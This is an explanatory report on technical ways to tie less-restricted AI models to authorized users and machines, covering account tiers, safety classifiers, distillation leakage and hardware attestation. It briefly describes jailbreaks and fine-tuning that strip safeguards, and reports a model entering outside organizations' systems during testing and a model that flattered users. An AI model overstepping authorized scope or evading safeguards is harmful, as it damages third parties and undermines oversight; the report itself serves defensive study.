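# Technical means of tying an AI model's permissive capabilities to an authorized setting

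## What it means to tie a permissive model to an authorized setting

AI developers usually train their models to refuse requests that could help someone do serious harm, such as writing software that breaks into computers or advising on work with dangerous viruses. Some people need that help for lawful work. Penetration testers attack a client's computers, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, and virologists handle pathogens to make vaccines. A developer can offer these users a version of its model that refuses less, provided that only approved people use it and only in approved circumstances. Technical means of enforcing this condition include ordinary account checks, encrypted models, hardware that reports on its own state, and training that makes a model's behavior depend on a key.

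### Dual-use requests and least privilege

A capability is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) gives two standard examples. Knowledge of how to make vaccines overlaps with knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and knowledge of cybersecurity can be used to protect computer systems or to attack them. A developer who offers the same model to everyone must either give such a capability to all users or withhold it from all of them.

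Reading a request more carefully often doesn't reveal whether it is safe to answer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker would type the same words. A safety system that sees only the words will therefore refuse some researchers and answer some attackers, who can spread a forbidden project over many ordinary-looking questions. Having users explain who they are doesn't help much, because anyone can type a false explanation. The stakes were already considerable in 2025, when, according to a study that Wybitul cites, leading models had more tacit knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists.

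In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the computer security principle of least privilege: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The military rule of need-to-know is one instance. The principle limits the damage from both accidents and malice, and it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. It underlies access control, the practice of letting each user do only what that user's authorization covers. Roland and colleagues apply the principle to AI. A developer would match the capabilities in each deployment to the level of trust and need in that setting, so a penetration tester, for example, would get help with hacking but not with virology.

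### What a model has and what it shows

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple, connected computing units. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that set the strength of the connections. Anyone who holds a usable copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other data, from which it gains broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen data to adapt it to a task or a manner of answering.

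Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Many developers add safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller models that block requests and answers they classify as dangerous. Both safeguards guard against dangerous outputs but leave the underlying knowledge in the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges this about the company's own protections.

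A model can have a capability without showing it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and as possessing the capability if it does so with at least one reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a test of whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary in the prompt. It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability under this definition, because an untried prompt might bring it out. The paper also notes that the definition misses capabilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out, so a model that is harmless when users can only prompt it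 can be dangerous if they can also train it.

### Permissive models and authorized settings

A permissive model is a model or configuration that carries out sensitive requests the ordinary version refuses or blocks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced one such model, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, for defenders in a trusted access program, which gives vetted users fewer restrictions. OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT‑5.5. An unchanged model behind classifiers that block fewer requests would also fit the definition. In both cases the ordinary version already has most of the permissive version's capabilities, so a developer who guards only the permissive copy protects less than it may seem.

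An authorized setting is the combination of person, machine, purpose and supervision for which someone has approved permissive use. Suppose a security firm has a license to run a permissive model on its own servers and to use it against a client's test network, a set of computers that the client has put aside for the exercise. The approval answers four questions:

- Who asks? The firm's named penetration testers.
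- On which machine? The servers in the firm's locked room.
- For what purpose? Finding weaknesses in that one network, during the agreed weeks.
- Under what supervision? A senior colleague reads the logs and can stop a session.

These parts differ much in how well a computer can check them. Systems have verified identities for decades, though Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish authenticating a person (verifying who they are) from authorizing them (granting them access to something). A server can report what it is and what software it runs. Purpose is harder to check because it exists mostly in paperwork and in people's heads. Before it widens access to its cyber models, OpenAI wants to be surer of the user's identity and of two things that concern purpose: the computers the user aims the model at and the permission for the work.

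### Binding and leakage

A binding is a technical mechanism that makes permissive behavior available in the authorized setting and unavailable outside it. The firm's testers can check that the behavior is available by trying the model in that setting. Its unavailability elsewhere is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a negative requirement, because proving it would require showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. An experiment can disprove it by finding a way around the binding, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

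Few mechanisms cover all four parts of a setting. A password ties permissive behavior to whoever knows the password, and a hardware check ties it to a machine. Designers can require both. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege and recommend it where feasible. If a lock needs two keys and different people keep them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

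Leakage is permissive capability reaching an unauthorized setting. It can travel by four routes:

- Credentials: someone presents a valid login, key or password outside the approved combination. This may be a thief, or the rightful holder with another purpose in mind.
- Weights: a usable copy of the model ends up on a machine, or in hands, that the approval does not cover.
- Behavior: the model acts permissively although the condition for doing so is absent, for instance because it treats an unapproved situation as an approved one.
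- Outputs: something the model produced in a proper session, such as working attack code, passes to people outside.

A binding on the model can do least to stop its capabilities from leaving through its outputs. Saltzer and Schroeder describe control over information after its release as "putting strings on information", and in 1975 they found the few computer systems that attempted it incomplete. An AI model's outputs may also carry more than a single piece of attack code, because they can be used to train another model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a stronger model's answers, and Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model have been enough to fine-tune highly capable models. Enough transcripts from the security firm could, in principle, teach part of the skill to a model with no such binding.

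### Measures that resemble binding

Binding a capability to an authorized setting is different from removing it for everyone. A developer can remove a capability by data filtering, which leaves material on a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A developer can also try to remove it by unlearning, which is further training that suppresses what the model has already learned. Neither method distinguishes between users, so a security firm loses the capability just as a criminal does. A developer could instead train a separately filtered model for each class of user. Roland and colleagues call this the gold standard for access control, but each model needs its own expensive training run, so they propose removable modules inside a single model.

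A sandbox limits what a model can reach. If the firm's firewall lets the servers connect only to the client's test network, the model can attack only that network from those servers. The model itself is still as permissive as before, though, and the firewall no longer restricts it if a thief takes a server out of the building.

Watermarking helps an investigator trace material to its source after the event. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output, or sometimes in its weights. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a comparable device, an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can still get the papers, but only by breaking the cabinet, which reveals the theft. Watermarks are somewhat less reliable, since Bengio and colleagues warn that people can forge or remove them.

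A contractual promise obliges the firm to keep to the approved use and may make violations expensive. Saltzer and Schroeder class contracts as external mechanisms, alongside ignorance and barbed wire fences. A technical binding still depends on the contract, because someone has to write down what the authorized setting is before any mechanism can enforce it.

### Three levels of adversary

The strength of a binding depends on what an adversary can do. Bengio and colleagues order the ways of sharing a model by how much access they give, from a chat application, to a programming interface, to a fine-tuning service, to weights that anyone can download. Adversaries can be ordered by their access in the same way.

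A prompt-only adversary can send text to the model and read its answers. The provider runs classifiers on this traffic, logs it, and can close the adversary's account.

A fine-tuning adversary can also upload training examples to a provider's service and use the altered model, which still runs on the provider's machines. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this access separately from direct access to the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records that researchers have weakened safety training through such a service. Doing so is far cheaper when the weights are public, and it is then irreversible.

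An adversary who has a model's weights has a usable copy of the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such a person can trivially disable any filter outside the model and can fine-tune away the safeguards inside it. They hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only aim to make the process onerous. The developer also can't take a copy back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then returned to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights were being downloaded over 3 million times a month.

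An adversary's level depends on their access, not their rank or motive. The security firm runs the model on its own servers, so its system administrator may well be a weight-holder just by doing their normal job, unless encryption or special hardware keeps the weights out of reach.

### Four cases at the security firm

Four things that could go wrong at the firm put the definitions to the test.

| Case | What departs from the approval | Route of leakage | Adversary |
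|---|---|---|---|
| An employee misuses the model | Purpose | Credentials; also outputs, if results leave the firm | Usually prompt-only |
| A thief has an employee's login details | Person and purpose; also machine, if the login works from elsewhere | Credentials | Usually prompt-only |
| A thief takes the server | Person, purpose and supervision | Weights | Weight-holding, if the thief can read the weights |
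| An employee aims the model at the wrong network in good faith | Purpose | Behavior | None |

If an employee stays late and uses the model against a former employer, that is leakage, even though her login is valid, the server is the right one and nothing has left the building. An authorized setting is a combination of conditions, including the user, the hardware and the purpose, and here the purpose has changed. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in shared computer systems was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. This employee would pass checks on both identity and hardware. Only a check on purpose, or a supervisor who reads the logs, has a chance of catching her.

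Someone who steals login details is the easiest of the four to deal with. If the login works from anywhere, the thief gets all of the employee's access. Adding a second key, by making the login work only from the firm's servers, means the thief must break into those servers too.

A thief who steals the server has the hardware that the approval named, so a check of the machine's identity alone could still pass. The binding must also depend on something else, such as a decryption key that stays outside the server until someone else releases it. If the weights are encrypted and the thief never obtains the key, the theft does not count as leakage, because it gives no one a usable capability.

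In the last case a tester mistypes an address, or the client supplies a wrong one, and the model attacks a stranger's computers while everyone involved believes the work is authorized. Purpose therefore has to mean the task and targets named in the approval, not what the user has in mind. The case belongs under behavior because nobody abused a credential and the model treated an unapproved network as an approved one, though from the model's side the session may look the same as the dishonest employee's. Something similar has happened in practice. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude entered the systems of three outside organizations on three separate occasions during testing. At the security firm, the sandbox would probably do more to prevent this mistake than any check on the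 tester's identity, because a firewall that allows traffic only to the client's addresses stops the attack whatever the tester and the model believe.

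## Access decided by the provider: verified accounts and restricted model versions

The security firm in the examples above ran its permissive model on its own servers. OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep the weights of their strongest models on their own machines or those of their cloud partners, and customers send requests over the internet. The provider ties permissive behavior to an account by checking which account sent each request, then choosing which model answers and which safeguards apply.

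Because customers never hold the weights, the provider can withdraw access it granted by mistake. OpenAI did this in 2026 after finding a technical fault in its process for verifying individual users. It apologized to the holders of the affected accounts and offered to consider new applications under its current rules. Developers of downloadable models cannot withdraw access this way, and a provider loses the ability if its weights are stolen or leaked. To protect the weights of GPT‑6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model and isolated its internal systems more strictly.

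### Two ways to build a permissive version

A safety classifier may block a request for help with an attack, or the model may decline it because of its refusal training. A provider who wants a permissive version can relax the classifiers, retrain the model, or do both.

OpenAI retrained the model to make GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, and did so again in August 2026 for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which it built on the general-purpose GPT‑5.6 Sol. It also created an access tier called Daybreak Blue, in which approved defenders use the ordinary model without the outer safeguards that screen their requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced cybersecurity requests that each version completed in an internal evaluation:

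| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards raised the rate by only half a percentage point. The refusal training alone stopped nearly all of these requests, so OpenAI had to retrain the model to get permissive behavior. The result probably doesn't apply to routine defensive work, because OpenAI chose requests about advanced techniques, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login. The evaluation also counts answers whether or not they work.

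GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, the permissive version, did better than the ordinary model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, on some tests and worse on others. OpenAI trained it for skill as well as for fewer refusals, and it was better at turning known flaws into working attacks. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. On a harder test of writing attacks, GPT‑5.6 Sol did best in the standard setting.

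Anthropic varied the classifiers instead. In June 2026 it launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers that screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5.

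This design lets a provider lift safeguards one subject at a time. Anthropic planned a separate program in which selected biologists would use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still in place. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. The split has remained through two updates. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions again share one underlying model, and organizations apply for Mythos through either a cybersecurity or a life sciences program.

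Retraining leaves OpenAI with an additional model to test, guard and eventually retire. OpenAI will remove GPT‑5.5‑Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, less than nine months after its release. Anthropic can change a customer's safeguards without changing the weights, but its classifiers are separate programs, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos. Someone who stole OpenAI's ordinary model would have a model still trained to refuse. That protection may not last, since Casper and colleagues hold that a person with the weights can remove such training by fine-tuning.

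### Why the classifiers block harmless requests

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. A simple calculation explains why a provider might choose this. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability *p* that a request is harmful. Let *H* be the cost of answering a harmful request and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

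*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If a harmful answer is 999 times as bad as a needless block, the provider should block any request with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests just above that threshold are harmless. These numbers are invented, but any provider that fears a very large *H* will block many harmless requests.

Handing the request to Opus 4.8 makes *B* smaller, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. A smaller *B* justifies a lower threshold if Opus 4.8's answer is safe enough. The fallback therefore makes over-blocking more tolerable and gives Anthropic a reason to do more of it.

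At launch the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate differed greatly between users. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5 it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, partly because it was no longer certain that the narrow set was enough. A biologist would have met this fallback constantly, and an accountant perhaps never. Anthropic said it would narrow the safeguards over time, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reports that the company expected fewer fallbacks on benign requests.

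The evidence that the classifiers stop misuse is fairly good, though it comes from Anthropic's own announcement. The main worry is a universal jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards for a wide range of requests. An outside bug bounty, which pays people to find such weaknesses, produced none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. To that end, it keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days.

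### OpenAI's access levels

The margin affects security professionals most, because their ordinary work resembles an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many of them had encountered high refusal rates across the leading models. Trusted access programs let these users bypass the margin without reducing it for everyone.

OpenAI's program began in February 2026 as a pilot, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, the company added tiers in which more verification unlocked stronger capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By May there were three levels: the ordinary GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.5 with trusted access, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber.

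OpenAI illustrated the first step up in access with a request to write a demonstration attack for a flaw that was already public. The ordinary version declined and offered defensive help. With trusted access, GPT‑5.5 wrote the attack and a deliberately vulnerable practice server to run it on. Safeguards at that level still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

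Since August the tiers have been called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI listed these terms at the end of November 2026:

| Level | Who can get it | Main uses | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Code review, threat modeling, patching | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, organizations and governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and earlier general models such as GPT‑5.6 Sol |
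| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with a few individual exceptions | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | The same models, plus GPT‑6 Astra, the GPT‑6.1 and GPT‑6.2 models, and GPT‑5.6 Cyber |

GPT‑6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, requires another approval in addition to Daybreak Red. The newest general models also require more trust than their predecessors. Blue users get relaxed safeguards on GPT‑5.6 Sol but only the standard safeguards on GPT‑6.2 Astra.

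Even after approval, an administrator has to turn Daybreak on for chosen employees or a particular project, and it must then be enabled for the request itself. This allows narrower access than OpenAI's terms did in June, when they told customers to reserve a whole organization or workspace for internal security work. A company can now serve the public from one project and do permissive work in another, without giving its customer service software the same permissions as its penetration testers.

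The login rules are mainly meant to prevent account theft. In May OpenAI required phishing-resistant protection for accounts with enhanced access, and it later told individual Daybreak users to adopt hardware security keys by September 1. A hardware security key is a small device that produces a cryptographic signature at login. The signature works only for the genuine site, so a thief who tricks a user with a fake login page gets nothing reusable. Under the May rules, organizations could instead declare that their own sign-on system resisted phishing, and OpenAI relied on that declaration.

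OpenAI also forbids customers from reselling access, passing other people's requests through their account (proxying), or building Daybreak into products for outsiders. Without this rule, one approved account could serve any number of unapproved people. For example, if the security firm put a chat window on its website and forwarded whatever visitors typed, every visitor's requests would reach OpenAI under the firm's valid credentials.

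Technical controls can help a provider enforce the rule, but not completely. For GPT‑6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. A stolen credential therefore won't work from outside the approved network, but requests forwarded by a service inside that network would still get through. An address also identifies only the connection, while attested hardware can identify the machine behind it. OpenAI has a separate partner program for companies that want to serve customers, and Axios names Accenture, IBM and Cisco among the firms that may put the models into security products and services.

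### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group of users. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Fortune (2026) reported that about 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software would get access. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available.

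Anthropic did not expect the restriction to hold back dangerous capabilities for long. In its account of the project's expansion, it predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. On that view, restricted access is a way to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic widened the circle over the summer, and in October it reorganized its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them as follows:

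- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Individuals can apply as well as organizations, and there is no default limit on the number of users.
- Red Team Access covers authorized penetration testing and the writing of attack tools. It is for organizations only, with up to 75 approved users.
- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant in collaboration with the US government.

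All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic adjusts the cybersecurity safeguards to the tier, so the name Mythos no longer refers to a single configuration. An independent researcher with a passport, a phone camera and a paid plan can now apply for a version of the model class that only selected organizations could use in April. Anthropic aims to decide on each application within two days.

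For the higher tiers, Anthropic also examines the work. A penetration testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's in-house team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Unlike most of the other requirements, this confirmation concerns purpose and target, but the applicant gives it only once, on a form. Anthropic doesn't ask to see the permission for each test before the model helps.

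Many programs identify themselves with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. In Anthropic's developer console, Defense Access permits only API keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15 it will not permit API keys at all. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn them off. If an organization exceeds its user limit in either of those tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

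Like OpenAI, Anthropic restricts access to internal use by default. A security firm that works for clients needs a second approval, usually for a managed service, in which the firm's own staff run the model. The client never prompts the model and receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

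An earlier version of the program's page gives some reasons for turning applicants away. Anthropic considers whether someone might divert the capabilities or compel the organization to hand over access, and it takes more care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These risks remain even if the applicant is honest and its login is secure.

### Where the account check fell short

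In April 2026, the month Project Glasswing started, people without authorization used Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment. This kind of leakage doesn't require stealing weights. A supplier often needs some access to do its job, and the provider then depends on how well the supplier controls its staff, machines and credentials. Anthropic's current rules address part of the problem. A company that relies on outside testers can't add them to its account for Red Team Access, because Anthropic tells the testing firm to apply for itself. Applicants for that tier must declare that they run background checks and control the devices.

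The second failure resulted from a government action rather than an intrusion. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw them, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It posted an apology to customers, and the models returned on July 1.

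An account check can enforce only conditions for which the provider has reliable data. Fable 5 was open to the public, and an email address and a payment card don't establish a user's citizenship. Even a company account that has passed a business check may be used by employees of many nationalities. Since Anthropic could not separate permitted users from the others, it had to shut out everyone, including vetted defenders in the United States, for nearly three weeks. Providers could collect proof of nationality from everyone in advance, but that would heavily burden users of a product meant for the general public.

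### Answers that leave the setting

Some answers are meant to leave the authorized setting, such as those written for a penetration tester's report to a client. Anthropic's rule for managed services limits what leaves by putting a reviewer between the model and the client, but it can't stop an approved user from copying a working attack program out of the session.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, can use the same leak to copy skills, even when each answer is harmless by itself. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of leading American models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI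 models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had also trained models on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web, in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among them. Reuters reports that Chinese officials had already responded to such complaints in July talks by defending distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

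Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Reuters reviews also concern American models in general, so they are strong evidence of large-scale output leakage but weaker evidence about permissive versions, which far fewer people can use. Permissive versions would be especially useful for distillation, however, because their transcripts contain the kind of answer that ordinary versions do not give.

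Providers have a few countermeasures against distillation. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as part of a distillation attempt, Anthropic has Opus 4.8 answer it, so the would-be copier learns from a weaker model. The 30-day record of traffic helps the company find attacks spread over many requests. Identity checks make it harder to open large numbers of accounts in the permissive tiers. The dual-use problem applies to all of these measures, since a request that serves distillation can be identical to a student's question. The provider has to infer the purpose from patterns in the traffic, and Anthropic has not published how often it infers correctly.

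### What an account establishes

An individual account secured by a hardware key and tied to a checked passport is good evidence of who is asking. The evidence is weaker for organizations because Anthropic verifies the organization and the applicant, but an administrator can then add colleagues from the approved team without a new application. The provider relies on the administrator to add the right people and on those people not to share their sessions.

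The provider learns an applicant's purpose mostly from a description on an application form. Monitoring can reveal some abuse later, which is why Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data. But the dishonest employee from the earlier example may send nearly the same requests as a colleague with a signed contract.

The target is the hardest of these to verify from an account, so providers leave much of that check to the customer and the model. OpenAI advises customers to run the models in isolated environments and to specify which systems and actions they have authorized. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. If a researcher sets the wrong scope, such a model can follow its training and still attack a stranger's systems. The model may also misjudge the scope itself, as happened in tests of models running without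 safeguards.

Examples that OpenAI published in May 2026 illustrate the gap. A user asked for a test of an attack on a live internet address, represented in the example by a placeholder. GPT‑5.5 with trusted access declined and suggested a defensive check of the user's own systems. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber wrote the attack for that address and tested it on a local practice server. The one-line request did not show who owned the address or whether they had agreed to the test.

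## Hardware attestation: checking the machine before the model runs

An account check works as long as the provider keeps the weights on its own machines. The security firm in the earlier examples runs its permissive model on servers in its own locked room, where an administrator could ordinarily copy the weights. To prevent this, the provider can encrypt the weights before delivery and keep the decryption key until the firm's server has produced a signed hardware report identifying its device and running software. Producing and checking this report is called attestation, and handing over the key after a successful check is called key release.

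Both depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory should be unreadable even to the machine's operator. On current servers the TEE is often a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs on part of the physical one. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds.

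### From a key in the chip to a key for the model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describe much the same sequence:

1. The manufacturer builds a private signing key into the chip. Anyone can check the chip's signatures with a matching public key, but only the chip can make them.
2. As the machine starts, it measures each piece of software before running it. A measurement is a hash, a short string computed from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file.
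3. A verifier, which is a program the provider trusts, sends the machine a nonce (a random number for one-time use). The chip signs a report that contains the nonce and the measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of values that the provider accepted in advance.
5. If everything matches, a key service sends the decryption key to the TEE, which decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

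The nonce stops anyone from passing the check by replaying an earlier report. The model's key also needs protection during delivery, because it passes through software that the operator controls. The TEE therefore generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in the signed report. The key service encrypts the model's key with that public key, so only the TEE can decrypt it.

Attestation depends on the signing key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could sign a false report. NVIDIA states in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* that it fuses this key into its GPUs during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host machine.

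### A single changed driver

The machine usually combines its measurements in a register, a small store that software can add to but not overwrite. If *H* is the hash function, *C*ᵢ the next component to load and ‖ the joining of two strings, then the register's new value is

*R*ᵢ = *H*(*R*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*C*ᵢ)).

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. Suppose the provider has approved an image (a complete software package for the virtual machine) with five components, and an administrator at the security firm then installs a different GPU driver. The values below are invented and much shorter than real ones, which can be 96 characters long.

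| Component | Hash, approved image | Register | Hash, changed image | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | 4a1c | 91e0 | 4a1c | 91e0 |
| Operating system kernel | b7d2 | 3c58 | b7d2 | 3c58 |
| GPU driver | 06fe | d41b | 9e33 | 72a6 |
| Model server | c815 | 5f07 | c815 | e8d9 |
| Network rules | 2d90 | a6c4 | 2d90 | 1b3f |

The chip is genuine and the signature is valid, but the check fails because the signed report contains 1b3f and the verifier's list contains a6c4. The key service therefore doesn't send the key, and the firm's copy of the model stays encrypted. Of the five components, only the driver differs from the approved version, but the register's value differs from that step onwards, and the administrator can't feasibly choose a later component that brings it back to a6c4.

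A new driver would fail the check whether it contained spyware or an urgent security fix. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* therefore calls for someone to record and approve the new measurements before the key service resumes production. A firm that patches its driver on a Friday evening might be without its model until Monday. Under the tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, even an unapproved number of virtual processors should leave the machine without a key.

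When the provider finds a flaw in an approved image, it also has to remove that image's measurement from the list, because the flawed version would otherwise continue to pass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that failing to do this could have devastating results.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

Large models run mainly on GPUs, processors that perform many calculations at once. A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so a TEE on the main processor doesn't cover it. Red Hat (2026) lists four conditions for extending the TEE to the GPU. The GPU must support confidential computing (computing in attested TEEs), the operator must start it in that mode, its link to the main processor must be secure, and it must pass attestation before use.

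NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to protect both data and code in this way. In confidential mode, it blocks outside access to its protected memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor. It also disables its performance counters, since precise timings can reveal something about the data. The GPU produces its own signed report, which a verifier needs in addition to the processor's report. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both reports together and supports the H100 and its successor, the B200.

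A model too large for one GPU runs on several, which constantly pass intermediate results to one another. According to NVIDIA's release notes, these results travel unencrypted in the H100 generation's multi-GPU mode. The Blackwell-generation B200 and B300 can encrypt the links among up to eight GPUs. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA is extending encryption to a whole rack of equipment with the Rubin generation.

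Some accelerators have no such features. For these, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which the system attaches the accelerator to the processor's TEE and lets nothing else reach it. They caution that this isn't fully secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

Outsiders have trouble judging even the native version. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, call NVIDIA's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and had to piece together how it works themselves. A model provider who relies on attestation has to trust the chipmakers instead of the customer's administrator.

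### The confidential inference design

Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, worked with Anthropic on a design for three parties who don't trust one another: the model's owner, the user, and the company that runs the machines. The design assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

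The TEE runs a loader, a program that fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key and answers requests. The loader contains no secrets of its own, so one loader can serve many models and all parties can read its source code. They have good reason to, because a program that can decrypt weights could also leak them. But whoever compiles the loader could add something that isn't in the source. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and confirms that the results are identical.

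The location of the key service matters at least as much. The paper considers three places:

- A cloud company's key service is the most convenient. However, anyone who takes over the model owner's cloud account could rewrite the rule that reserves decryption for the TEE.
- A key service on the model owner's own machine removes that danger, but the owner has to build it securely and connect it over an outside network.
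- A key service inside the TEE keeps the key in protected memory for its whole life. This is harder to engineer, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

RAND, a US research organization, recommends confidential computing for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's requirements effectively call for the third option. They also suggest that owners of particularly risky models keep the key service offline except when a machine has to load the weights.

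### Running a proprietary model on the customer's premises

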